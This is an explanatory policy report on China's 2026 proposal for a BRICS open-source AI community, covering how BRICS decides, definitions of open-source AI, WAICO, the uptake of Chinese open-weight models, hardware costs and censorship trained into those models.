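# Xi Jinping's Proposal for a BRICS Open-Source AI Community

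## What was proposed, and the background needed to judge it

On 13 September 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that China would take the lead in building an open-source artificial intelligence community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. He also promised seminars, training courses and cooperation on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and process language and code (Xi 2026, *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第二阶段会议的讲话（全文）*, the Chinese text of the speech). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* that the New Delhi Declaration, the joint statement the leaders had adopted the day before, does not mention the community. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the community had opened, and China does not appear to have named a host, a budget or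 a starting date.

The proposal's significance depends on what an announcement at a BRICS summit commits anyone to, and on what "open source" means for an AI model.

### How BRICS works

In 2001 a Goldman Sachs economist coined the name BRIC for Brazil, Russia, India and China, and the four governments later adopted it. According to BRICS Brasil's *About the BRICS*, their foreign ministers first met in 2006 and their leaders in 2009. South Africa joined soon afterwards, adding the S. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined at the start of 2024, and Indonesia a year later.

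That makes ten members, and sources disagree on whether Saudi Arabia is the eleventh. India, which chaired the group in 2026, counted it as a full member in the official factsheet behind IANS's *India plays key role as BRICS shapes an inclusive global order* (2026). *Life After Expansion* (Dória and de Carvalho, 2025) counts ten full members. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*, written by the Brazilian hosts of 2025, says "ten countries" and then lists eleven. BRICS treats Saudi Arabia as a member, but the Saudi government has never plainly confirmed that it accepted its 2023 invitation, and Saudi reporting on the New Delhi summit described the kingdom's foreign minister as the representative of an invited country.

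Ten more states are partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners are invited to the leaders' summit and may endorse its final documents, but they have no say in decisions. The members were due to meet in New Delhi on the Saturday, with partners and other guests joining on the Sunday, according to IANS's *BRICS an expanding platform that has evolved as a significant global force* (2026). Xi therefore announced the community at the session meant to include partners and guests. He addressed it to "BRICS countries" and left open whether partners could take part.

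Official figures, which include Saudi Arabia, give BRICS 49.5 per cent of the world's population and about 40 per cent of its output. The output figure is for 2023 and uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. In *人工智能将成为金砖经济合作的新增长引擎*, a commentary in the magazine China Today, Zhao (2026) put the output share at about 30 per cent without stating a basis. That is close to the share at market exchange rates, which are a better guide to the ability to buy AI chips because chips are sold at world prices. At those rates, China alone produces more than half of the group's output.

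BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. The country in the chair sets priorities for one calendar year, organises and pays for the meetings, and hosts the summit. For India's year in the chair, the leaders counted more than four hundred meetings and engagements in thirty Indian cities in their declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). China is due to take the chair in 2027, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026), and will then be able to put its own projects on the calendar.

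The chair cannot overrule other members, though, because BRICS decides by consensus. Any single member can block a joint declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) explained. This nearly happened in September. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reported that Iran and the United Arab Emirates disagreed over the conflict in the Middle East, and that the declaration went through only after late negotiations between them. In May the foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint text, so India issued a statement in its own name that referred to the differing views of "some members", according to Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026).

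Enlargement has made agreement harder. Dória and de Carvalho studied Brazil's year as chair and found that it coped by refining the agenda, choosing language that could include everyone and taking decisions in phases. The resulting agreements are likely to be vague, because governments that can each veto a text will mostly sign one that requires little of them.

### What a summit can produce

Xi announced five initiatives at the summit on 13 September, the first of which was the AI community. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists the others: a partnership of special economic zones, a digital cloud platform, help with smart factories and an alliance for training engineers. An initiative that a leader announces at a summit commits only that leader's country. China can therefore build a website and invite other countries to use it without anyone's permission, but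 the other members don't owe the project money, data or attendance. If China lets the project lapse, they can't hold it to its word except by embarrassing it.

An agreed line in a declaration carries more weight because every member has accepted it. Officials can cite it in later negotiations, and BRICS Brasil describes past declarations as a stock of shared decisions on which the group's work rests. But it is still a political commitment that no treaty backs and no court can enforce, and its practical effect depends heavily on how specific it is. In the New Delhi Declaration, the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. A government could honour that sentence without doing anything about AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, seemed aware of this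 problem when he closed the first day by calling it "our responsibility to translate these resolutions into tangible results".

The leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday, and Xi announced the community on Sunday. The declaration does not mention the community, which shows that the members had not endorsed it, not that they rejected it. Stan took the omission as a sign that Xi had failed to win the members over, but the dates make that inference shaky.

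The New Development Bank, which the five founding members of BRICS created to lend for infrastructure and development, required a much greater commitment. The five signed its founding agreement at their 2014 summit in Fortaleza, Brazil, and later ratified it. Each subscribed $10 billion of capital, a fifth of it payable in cash, and received an equal vote. The bank has a headquarters in Shanghai, a staff and outstanding loans. A founder that refused to pay its instalments would break the treaty.

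Xi asked for nothing of this kind for the AI community. He voiced support for the bank in the same speech but did not connect it to the community. Zhao, a commentator, suggested that the bank and other development banks could finance data centres and computing networks, but BRICS has made no such decision. China had pursued a treaty-based AI organization only two months earlier, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is separate from BRICS.

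### What can be open in an AI model

In ordinary software, open source has a fairly settled meaning, which is that the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. This definition fits AI models badly because most of what a model can do depends on its weights rather than on code that a person wrote. The weights are billions of numbers that the model learns in training, and a person can't understand them by reading them. A developer can publish the weights, the code, the training data or some mixture of them, and the licence can be permissive or restrictive.

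Suppose a health ministry in Addis Ababa wants a model that handles Amharic. If it can download a model's weights, a description of the architecture (how the weights fit together), and the program that runs the model, it can operate the model on its own machines. Patient data does not have to leave the building, and the developer cannot switch off the ministry's copy. The ministry can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own examples, such as Amharic clinic notes.

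Running an open-weight model requires hardware with enough memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for the weights alone, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger.

The ministry's engineers could learn from the training code how the developer made the model, including the sequence of steps, the settings and the filters applied to the text. They could then try the same method on other data, though only at a small scale, since few organisations can afford to repeat a large training run.

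Developers withhold training data more often than any other part of a model, for reasons of copyright, privacy or competition. Without it, the ministry can test how well the model writes Amharic, but it cannot look up how much Amharic text the model learned from, where that text came from, or whether someone had removed material on certain subjects. It also cannot rebuild the same model from scratch.

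The licence determines what the ministry may lawfully do with files it already holds. Some licences permit nearly everything, while others set conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the training data and code stay private. Politicians and reporters often call such models open-source, but whether they qualify depends on the definition of open-source.

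The European Union needed a legal test because its AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open models. Stan explained that the provider of a free and open-source general-purpose model does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply it to companies that build on the model or appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk have the full set of duties, however open the licence. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

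The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a stricter test for AI in October 2024. The initiative started with what people should be free to do with a system (use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it), then worked out what a skilled person would need to do those things.

| Part of the model | EU exemption for open models | Open Source Initiative definition |
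|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Available under open terms |
| Architecture | Information public | Covered by the code requirement |
| Training code | Not required | Complete code required |
| Training data | A public summary, which every provider owes anyway | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system; the data itself may stay private where it cannot lawfully be shared |
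| Licence | Free use, modification and distribution, with no charge for access | Use for any purpose, study, modification and sharing |

So a model can pass the European test but fail the Open Source Initiative's if its developer publishes the weights and architecture under a permissive licence but withholds the training code. Many of the best-known open-weight models are in this position. Some free-software campaigners objected that a developer can meet the Initiative's stricter definition while withholding data. Meta, whose Llama models don't meet the definition, also disputed it.

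Xi did not say what would count as open source. If the community offers only open-weight models, which are commonly called open source, members will be able to run and adapt them but will lack what they need to reproduce them. The promised training courses might help a little with that, depending on what they teach.

### What a model-sharing platform does

An online open-source AI community is mostly a place to store files, with tools for finding and discussing them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one. A developer creates a page for a model, uploads the weights, states the licence and writes a "model card", a short document on what the model is for and how it performed in tests. Other people download the model, fine-tune it and upload their own versions with a link to the original. They also share datasets, report faults and post small demonstrations that run in a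 web browser.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, launched a similar platform, ModelScope, in 2022. ModelScope has many users in China, partly because people on the mainland have had trouble reaching Hugging Face since 2023.

Uploading a model to either site does not loosen its licence, and someone still has to pay for the computers that run it. The site's operator decides what to host and whom to admit, and it has to obey the law where it is based. Hugging Face has to comply with American sanctions, which is a concern for users in Iran or Russia. A platform in China would have to follow Chinese rules on content and data. Who runs the BRICS community, and from where, will therefore matter to members at least as much as which models it hosts.

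The community may not need a new platform. Xi's speech used the Chinese word 专区, which Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translated as "zone" and the official English text as "community". On a website, the word usually means a dedicated section. A BRICS page on ModelScope with a selection of models, translated model cards and a calendar of courses would fit, and China could open one without asking any other member.

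## China's AI diplomacy before the summit, 2023 to July 2026

Xi had been putting AI proposals to other governments for three years before he spoke in New Delhi. These went to BRICS, the United Nations and conferences in China, and led to a new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Open source and training for developing countries appeared early and repeatedly in the proposals, so much of the September offer would have been familiar to governments that had followed Chinese AI diplomacy.

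### First steps in BRICS and at the United Nations

At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, Xi told the other BRICS leaders that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group soon. He wanted it to exchange information, cooperate on technology and work towards shared standards for governing AI. The group would be part of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a telecommunications research network whose Chinese branch is in Shenzhen. It could write reports and suggest standards, but could not require governments to adopt them.

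Two months later Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative, a statement of principles, says that every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and that no country should use a technological monopoly or unilateral measures to cut others off from the supply chain. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China the day before.

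In the same text, China called on countries to share AI knowledge and to open-source AI technology, and it supported talks at the UN about an international body to govern AI. The open-source community and WAICO therefore both have roots in a 2023 document. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a global public good developed under the UN.

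China next took the training part of its agenda to the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. The Chinese resolution was not binding and came with no money, so supporting it committed governments to very little. But it gave China a text that nearly every government had accepted, and Xi was still citing it two years later.

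In September 2024, in its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, China promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

### The China-BRICS center

At the Kazan summit in Russia in October 2024, Xi announced that China had "recently launched" a China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends the 16th BRICS Summit and Makes an Important Statement* (2024). He told the other members that they were welcome to take part in the center, whereas he had described the study group as something the members agreed on together.

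The AI centre was one of five bodies Xi listed that day. China would also set up a research centre on deep-sea resources, a centre on special economic zones, a centre for industrial competencies and a digital cooperation network. For digital education, he promised ten learning centres in BRICS countries and training for 1,000 administrators, teachers and students over five years. The ministry's summary gives no such figures for the AI centre, nor a budget or work programme.

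By the summer of 2026 it was hard to tell where the center stood in China's plans. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi listed China's AI projects since 2023 (*Full text*, 2026). He named the 2023 initiative, the UN resolution, the 2024 action plan, the later AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, and WAICO, but not the center. The omission is little evidence of how active the center had been, because everything he named was open to countries outside BRICS.

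But in the same speech he promised to develop an "AI application cooperation center" with BRICS. He didn't say whether this would be a second centre or a new name for the Kazan one, which China had already promised to BRICS.

### What BRICS leaders agreed at Rio

Brazil made AI a priority of its year as BRICS chair. At the Rio summit in July 2025, the leaders approved a statement on global AI governance alongside their joint declaration. D'Auria reported this in *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, an article for the Brazilian hosts, and wrote that it was the first time AI had been prominent on the group's agenda.

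In the joint declaration, the leaders called for AI governance that would reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. They wanted it to center on the UN, respect each country's laws, and ensure "broad and inclusive international collaboration and access". The separate statement also supported open-source cooperation in general terms as a way to widen access to AI.

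All the members, including India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, accepted this language at Rio. Xi was therefore not asking them to accept a new principle when he proposed an open-source community fourteen months later. But the members had not created a platform at Rio, assigned anyone to build one, or settled how open a model has to be. A government could support the Rio texts in full and still decline to use a site run by China.

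The emphasis on the UN was less convenient for Beijing. Members had said they wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, but less than three weeks later China proposed an AI organization outside the UN system.

### From the 2025 Action Plan to a treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, who had stood in for Xi at Rio, made the proposal on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Fudan University (2026) put the attendance at more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions. Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, took part.

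China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Part of the plan is close to the New Delhi proposal. In it, China called for cross-border open-source communities and secure open-source platforms, with safety guidelines and shared technical documentation. The aim was to lower the barriers to entry so that developers in different countries would not each have to start from nothing. But the plan was addressed to the whole world and did not commit China to building such a community for anyone in particular.

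Li's organization was just as vague at first. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet published a charter. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later.

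### What the WAICO agreement set up

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is an independent organization and not a UN agency.

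WAICO's formal purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC summarised three priorities for the organisation. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI tools with suppliers, and to encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together. The third is to support the UN, in particular the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

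The organization's functions also include technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising them and making different countries' systems work together, along with support for open source. The work on standards could matter more than the training. If the members agree on one safety test for medical models, a company whose products already meet it can sell in every member country without changing them, while its competitors have to adapt. China has by far the largest AI industry among the signatories, so its companies are the most likely to have that advantage. SESEC left open whether the arrangement would produce real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

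Any state may join WAICO. Developing Telecoms, a trade publication, reported that the agreement sets no conditions about values or systems of government. By contrast, members of the Global Partnership on AI, an older group linked to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, sign up to principles that include human rights and democratic values. Brazil belongs to both groups. *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (China Daily, 2026) describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organization devoted to AI. Although the Global Partnership is older, the claim holds if it means a free-standing organization with its own treaty.

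WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states or other intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC added that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership.

Neither SESEC's summary nor the foreign ministry's account of the signing covers funding or voting. The founders of the New Development Bank agreed at the start on equal contributions and equal votes, so that China could not use its larger economy to outvote the others. Most WAICO members could not afford large contributions. If China provides most of the money, its priorities will probably prevail under any voting rule, because the Council can only run programmes that someone is willing to fund.

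A state that signs an agreement of this kind usually has to ratify it before it is bound. China's legislature did so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first country to ratify and that it would keep working to get the organization running. The agreement had therefore been signed but not ratified by any country when Xi said in July that China's year-old vision was "now a reality", and this was still the case when the BRICS leaders met in September.

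### Which BRICS members signed

The 29 original signatories were mostly African and Asian states. SESEC listed them and the eight that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Ambassadors or a chargé d'affaires signed for most of these eight, and ministers signed only for Brunei and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a reposted Chinese notice.

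The membership covers most of BRICS but has some large gaps.

| | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 31 July 2026 | Not among the first 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS members | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Iran | Egypt, India, United Arab Emirates; also Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is disputed |
| BRICS partner countries | Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan | Vietnam | Bolivia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda |

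Guo said in November that 38 countries had become founding members since Xi announced the organization in July. He did not name the thirty-eighth.

Seven of the ten undisputed BRICS members had signed before the New Delhi summit, including all of the five oldest except India, which held the chair. Egypt and the Emirates had not signed either. Because BRICS decides by consensus, the signatories could not have made WAICO a BRICS project without these three countries. In New Delhi, Xi invited BRICS countries to join WAICO, although most members had already signed.

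A separate BRICS community could reach governments that are reluctant to join a Chinese-led treaty organization. They could download a model from a BRICS page or send engineers to a course without a parliamentary vote, and they could stop whenever they liked. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the most interesting cases, because they have far more money to spend on AI than most of the countries that signed.

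Belete Molla, Ethiopia's minister of innovation and technology, signed in Shanghai, and his ministry then presented WAICO membership as a sign of the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. Xinhua's report on the statement, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), mentioned no specific project, loan or computing centre that Ethiopia expected in return. An Asian diplomat, quoted by Reuters and cited by TNW, explained the appeal of joining more plainly, saying that China presents itself as the advocate of developing countries that the AI race is leaving behind.

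SESEC cited a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is high, since national figures add up to about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world. More than two-fifths of them live in China. Technical capability is even more concentrated in China, because few of the other members have companies that train large models from scratch.

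Developing Telecoms noted that no major American ally was among WAICO's founders. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains that Japan, Britain and India have joined (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). Pax Silica aims to secure the supplies needed for AI hardware, while WAICO deals with training, standards and the use of AI, so a country could have reasons to belong to both.

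### The pledges of 17 July 2026

The next day, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. Much of his speech was general advice to other countries. He asked them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", to keep AI under human control, and to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

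The specific promises came near the end and took up a single sentence. Over the next five years China would:

- give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes;
- develop AI application cooperation centres with BRICS and five other groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the Latin American and Caribbean bloc CELAC, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India);
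- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to give early warning of dangerous weather.

Five thousand places is a small number for the developing world. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an equal division would give each about 37 places over five years, or seven a year. That could be enough to train the few officials who write a country's AI policy, but hardly enough to supply a health ministry and several universities with people who can fine-tune and maintain a model. The value of the pledge also depends heavily on the length of the courses, which Xi did not specify. Under his wording, a place at a three-day seminar would count as one "opportunity", the same as a place on a six-month engineering course.

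The application centres are the vaguest of the three. Xi gave no locations, budgets or dates for them. "Application" suggests that they would help people use AI in farming, medicine or factories rather than develop new models. The groupings also overlap considerably. Ethiopia and South Africa belong to both the African Union and BRICS, Egypt to those two and the Arab League, and Indonesia to ASEAN and BRICS. An Egyptian agency could in theory seek help from three centres, but each might refer it to another.

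MAZU will be the easiest pledge to check, because a national weather service either uses the system or doesn't.

The leaders who came to Shanghai welcomed all this, and some described what their countries lacked. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI and that each should be able to develop its own digital infrastructure. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for access to data infrastructure and tools adapted to local needs. Guterres warned that computing power, data and expertise remained concentrated and that little AI investment reached developing countries. All of these remarks come from China Daily, a state newspaper that could be expected to select friendly ones. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised the plan for WAICO, but Thailand was not among the countries that had signed the day before.

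It is fair to judge the Chinese pledges by Tokayev's and Guterres's points. The promised training places and weather service help a country use AI well, but they do much less to give it computers. Without enough computers, a country will have trouble running a large open-weight model, even if the download is free.

The meeting closed with a chair's statement that urged action on unequal access to AI resources and more attention to capacity-building. Like the text India issued after the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in May, a chair's statement does not need the consent of every participant, and more than 100 countries and international organizations had sent people to Shanghai.

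### How much of the September offer was already there

The Shanghai speech came eight weeks before the one in New Delhi, and their promises overlap most clearly on seminars and training courses. In July, China had already promised 5,000 places to developing countries, and nearly all BRICS members count as such. It could therefore keep the September promise without adding any places, by reserving some of the 5,000 for BRICS. Members would gain from this only if they got more places than they would have anyway, or courses that suited them better.

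The July pledges included no direct equivalent of cooperation on large language models. A BRICS application centre might well have worked with such models, since most current AI tools for offices, schools and clinics are built on them, but Xi had not said so. The September wording adds a specific technology, one in which Chinese companies have a great deal to offer and most BRICS members have little of their own.

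China had been promoting open-source AI cooperation since before Xi proposed the BRICS community. It asked countries to open-source AI technology in 2023 and called for cross-border open-source communities in the 2025 Action Plan. WAICO's stated tasks include helping members build open-source ecosystems. A week before the Shanghai conference, Chinese officials at a UN meeting on AI presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW. None of these steps had produced a promise to build something specifically for BRICS. Xi made that promise in September and said that China would take the lead in carrying it out.

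The other items on the New Delhi list also resemble earlier proposals. In 2024 Xi told the Kazan summit that China would set up a centre on special economic zones, and in 2026 he proposed a partnership of such zones. The 2026 cloud platform is probably a successor to the 2024 digital cooperation network, and the alliance for training engineers is probably a successor to the centre for industrial competencies. The later projects may build on the earlier ones, or Chinese ministries may produce a similar list for each summit, changing the names more than the work. Telling which is true would require knowing whom each Kazan project had trained by 2026, what it had published and which members had taken part.

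The proposed community differs from most of these projects because much of what it would need already existed. Chinese companies had published the weights of hundreds of models, and developers in BRICS countries could already download them in July 2026.

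## Chinese open models and Beijing's debate over limiting them, 2025 to 2026

Most of what China could contribute to a BRICS community dates from January 2025 or later. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, a closed model, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but it startled investors. A week after R1's release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

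DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Companies have commercial reasons to release models this freely, as Webster explained in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A free release wins a start-up attention, which helps it find investors and staff. American chip controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model, but people who download a model supply their own chips. Alibaba can also hope that developers who like its free Qwen models will rent its cloud computers.

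### The models on offer in late 2026

The largest Chinese open model is Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, the day 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. Z.ai, another Beijing company, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The other main Chinese open models are DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, keep some of their models closed.

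The licences have mostly been generous. Alibaba has used Apache 2.0, another permissive standard licence, for much of the Qwen family. For K2, K3's predecessor, Moonshot added a condition to the MIT text requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. That condition would not affect a health ministry. But each release has its own licence, so a developer can choose stricter terms for the next one.

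CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks with private questions whose answers V4 could not have learned in training. K3 came out later and ranked higher, but rankings don't show how far apart the models are. Both American companies have since released stronger models, so a lag of some months is still a fair estimate.

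That lag would matter little to a clinic or a tax office. Price may matter more, and the Chinese advantage on price is real but uneven. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model chosen for its low cost, and found V4 more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

### Who uses them

Nobody can count the users of a model that runs on private machines, so researchers count downloads instead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed weekly downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Over the final year, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads and American developers for just under 16 per cent. Individuals and community groups made up much of the rest.

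Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that 63 per cent of new derivative models (versions that other people make by fine-tuning) on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama that month as the most downloaded family of language models. Both measures are rough, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly and many derivatives are experiments that their makers soon drop.

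Paid traffic is a better sign of real work. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of this traffic. Chinese open models' share rose from about 1 per cent of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to compare prices, so they probably adopted cheap Chinese models sooner than most businesses did.

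None of this shows much about individual BRICS countries. The best evidence by country is Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates DeepSeek's share of chatbot use from data on Microsoft's own devices, adjusted for differences between national markets.

| Country | Relation to BRICS | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| China | Member | 89% |
| Belarus | Partner | 56% |
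| Cuba | Partner | 49% |
| Russia | Member | 43% |
| Iran | Member | 25% |
| Ethiopia | Member | 11–14% |
| Uganda | Partner | 11–14% |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Belarus, Cuba, Russia or Iran, so DeepSeek had little American competition there. The Ethiopian and Ugandan figures are lower but are stronger evidence of DeepSeek's appeal, because people there could have used ChatGPT. However, Microsoft measured use of DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on the company's servers, so its users do not gain the independence that comes with having a copy of the model's weights.

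The United Arab Emirates has made the more demanding kind of use of an open model. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they made by further training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. This took skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, which the Emirates can afford and Ethiopia mostly can't. It didn't require an agreement with Alibaba or a BRICS platform.

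### What a ministry needs to run one

The Ethiopian health ministry that wanted an Amharic model would first have to work out how much memory to buy. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. New models commonly use 16 bits per weight. Engineers can round the weights to 4 bits, which cuts the memory to a quarter but loses some accuracy.

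| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The mid-sized model at 4 bits fits on a single professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A workstation with such a card might cost $15,000 and could serve a small team.

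To run K3, however, the ministry would need two servers, even at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could just about store the model, with almost no room left for the text it is processing. These chips usually come eight to a server. At an assumed $350,000 each, two servers would cost $700,000 before networking, cooling and spare parts. At 16 bits the ministry would need six servers, or $2.1 million. This is consistent with Webster's remark that the most capable models can require millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

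Large models usually activate only a fraction of their weights for each word. R1, for example, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion. This saves computation but not memory, since the next word may use different weights.

Renting sixteen chips instead of buying them would still cost about $420,000 a year, assuming $3 per chip per hour and round-the-clock use. The ministry could instead pay a company for access to a model on the company's servers. A thousand employees each using 50,000 tokens a day for 250 working days would use 12.5 billion tokens a year, which would cost $25,000 at $2 per million tokens.

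So a ministry of that size would pay about seventeen times as much to run K3 itself. It might still choose to for privacy and independence, but it could get most of that control far more cheaply by using a mid-sized model or sharing servers with universities and other ministries.

A ministry that uses an open-weight model avoids the licence fee and, above all, the cost of training a model from scratch. It still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers to fine-tune the model, for example on Amharic clinic notes, and check its answers. Russia and Iran also have trouble getting the chips, because American export controls bar Nvidia from selling to them.

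### Censorship, security flaws and weak safeguards

Chinese rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train some of that compliance into the weights, so it remains in downloaded copies wherever they are run. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) repeatedly asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent.

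CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Moonshot model from November 2025, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The Arabic result is reassuring for Egypt and the Emirates, but Amharic and Hindi would need their own tests.

Users can also train the censorship out. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that China censors, trained R1 to answer them factually and published the result as R1 1776. A university with good engineers could do the same. Most users will use the model unmodified, however, and they will find a slanted answer harder to notice than a refusal.

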